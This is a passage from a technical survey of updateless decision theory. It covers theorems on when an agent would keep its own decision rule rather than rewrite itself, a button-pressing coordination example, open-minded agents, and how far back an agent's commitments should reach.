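A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the puppies-and-rainbows case, making nothing gives (0, 0), which is 90 worse than the disagreement point for one hypothesis and 100 worse for the other. The product is 9,000, compared with zero at the disagreement point, so an agent that simply maximized the product would make nothing. The standard form of Nash's rule avoids this by considering only agreements that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point, and the commenter agreed that the flaw was easy to fix.

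### When an agent would keep its own rule

An agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself as an updateless one, and people have often assumed that an updateless agent would not rewrite itself further. Demski (2024) pointed out that nobody had proved this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several proofs. In its model, a policy assigns an action to each observation, and some actions change what the agent will do after other observations.

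Demski and colleagues begin with an agent that picks its whole policy at once. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour but no rewriting. For example, a robot could merely pretend to solder its own circuits. The paper assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The counterpart is then as good as the original, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

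They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, and so never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent must leave some of its thinking until it has to act. They therefore turn to Dai's original version of the theory, in which the agent chooses each action separately, still using its starting beliefs.

Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory wiped, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it gives probability q to having pressed red the first time, the expected value of its second choice is $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green. It therefore presses red if q is above two thirds, even though pressing green both times would earn more, which gives it a reason to rewrite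 itself.

Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. With this assumption and fairness, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. But they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts its decisions only because it assumes they are good.

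Their main theorem lets the agent reason about its own procedure instead. It knows that it will follow its rule, but not which actions the rule will produce. The theorem still needs several strong assumptions:

- Each act of rewriting changes the response to only one observation, and cannot force the agent to rewrite itself again.
- Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as already having that response.
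- The best response to one observation does not change when the agent also assumes the best response to another.
- The agent's estimate of how well its best action will turn out is at least as high as if it already knew which action that was.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* had already questioned the kind of fairness these proofs require. A programmer's decision today to build a machine that will do A is much like other people's decisions, but if the machine decides for itself in a thousand years, its decision will be more like those of other machines. The two ways of arriving at A may therefore differ in value for an agent that treats its choices as evidence of what similar agents will do. Demski replied that such proofs must assume that outcomes depend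 only on what an agent does, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The commenter agreed that this assumption would defeat the objection, but did not expect it to hold in general.

These theorems also use a single prior throughout, so they do not cover an open-minded agent, whose prior changes when it thinks of something new. Macé and colleagues list three reasons such an agent might want to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take too much computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, and other agents may respond better to a fixed plan, for instance because they can simulate it more easily.

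The theorems also don't cover an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows. Demski and colleagues would like to use a logical inductor, but its early probabilities are too arbitrary to base commitments on. The agent would need to set aside its early beliefs unless it had a good reason to keep them.

Demski and colleagues agree with *Doubts about Updatelessness* that an agent who watches practice tosses of a biased coin before Omega's game should use them to estimate the bias only if Omega takes those tosses as given. They want the agent to treat calculations the same way as these observations, but they have not found a method that guarantees it.

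One obstacle is deciding what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. The observation could be all of the agent's current beliefs, but a sentence describing them would be far longer than any sentence to which the agent had assigned a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat extended the inductor's prices to such sentences. Today's price for a statement must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities, so each change in the market becomes an ordinary case of conditioning. But an agent can meet this requirement by being certain that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues therefore propose further conditions and conjecture that some version of them would lead to a theorem.

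### How far back to commit

A 2025 forum post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, questions whether an agent should want so much consistency. An updateless agent keeps every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, even if it never made any. According to the post, updateless decision theorists disagree about how early that time should be. Some would go back as far as possible, even to before the agent existed, in case whoever built it was predicting what it would do. At that point the agent would have known only what pure reason can establish. The choice matters because different priors can lead to opposite actions, as Fallenstein's example of paperclips and staples illustrated.

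One could start instead from the time when the agent first knew some basic facts about the universe. According to the post, the agent did not commit itself then, because it had no time to think through every possible commitment. Retroactive commitments let it work them out later, as the need arises.

According to the post, extending this to logical beliefs seems to go too far. An agent that keeps its early probabilities for mathematical statements might follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Benson-Tilsen's thin prior would have to prevent this, and the post likewise expresses the hope for a prior that makes almost every commitment look bad until the agent is well informed.

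The post favours an agent that makes forward-looking commitments. The agent uses evidential decision theory, which rates an option by the outcome expected given that the agent chooses it. It applies this theory to whole policies, using everything it knows at the time, and binds itself to the best one. It would agree to pay Omega if it foresaw the game before the toss, but not if it first heard of the game after tails. If a digit of pi replaced the coin toss, the agent would have to bind itself before calculating the digit. DiGiovanni's view allows the same commitments, since it lets a person bind her later self if she really can.

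An agent can also make forward-looking commitments too early. If it can rewrite itself from the moment it starts running, it may bind itself when it knows almost nothing. The post suggests that the agent might need to do a good deal of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and could then use what it had learned. Whether it would learn enough by then depends on its design.
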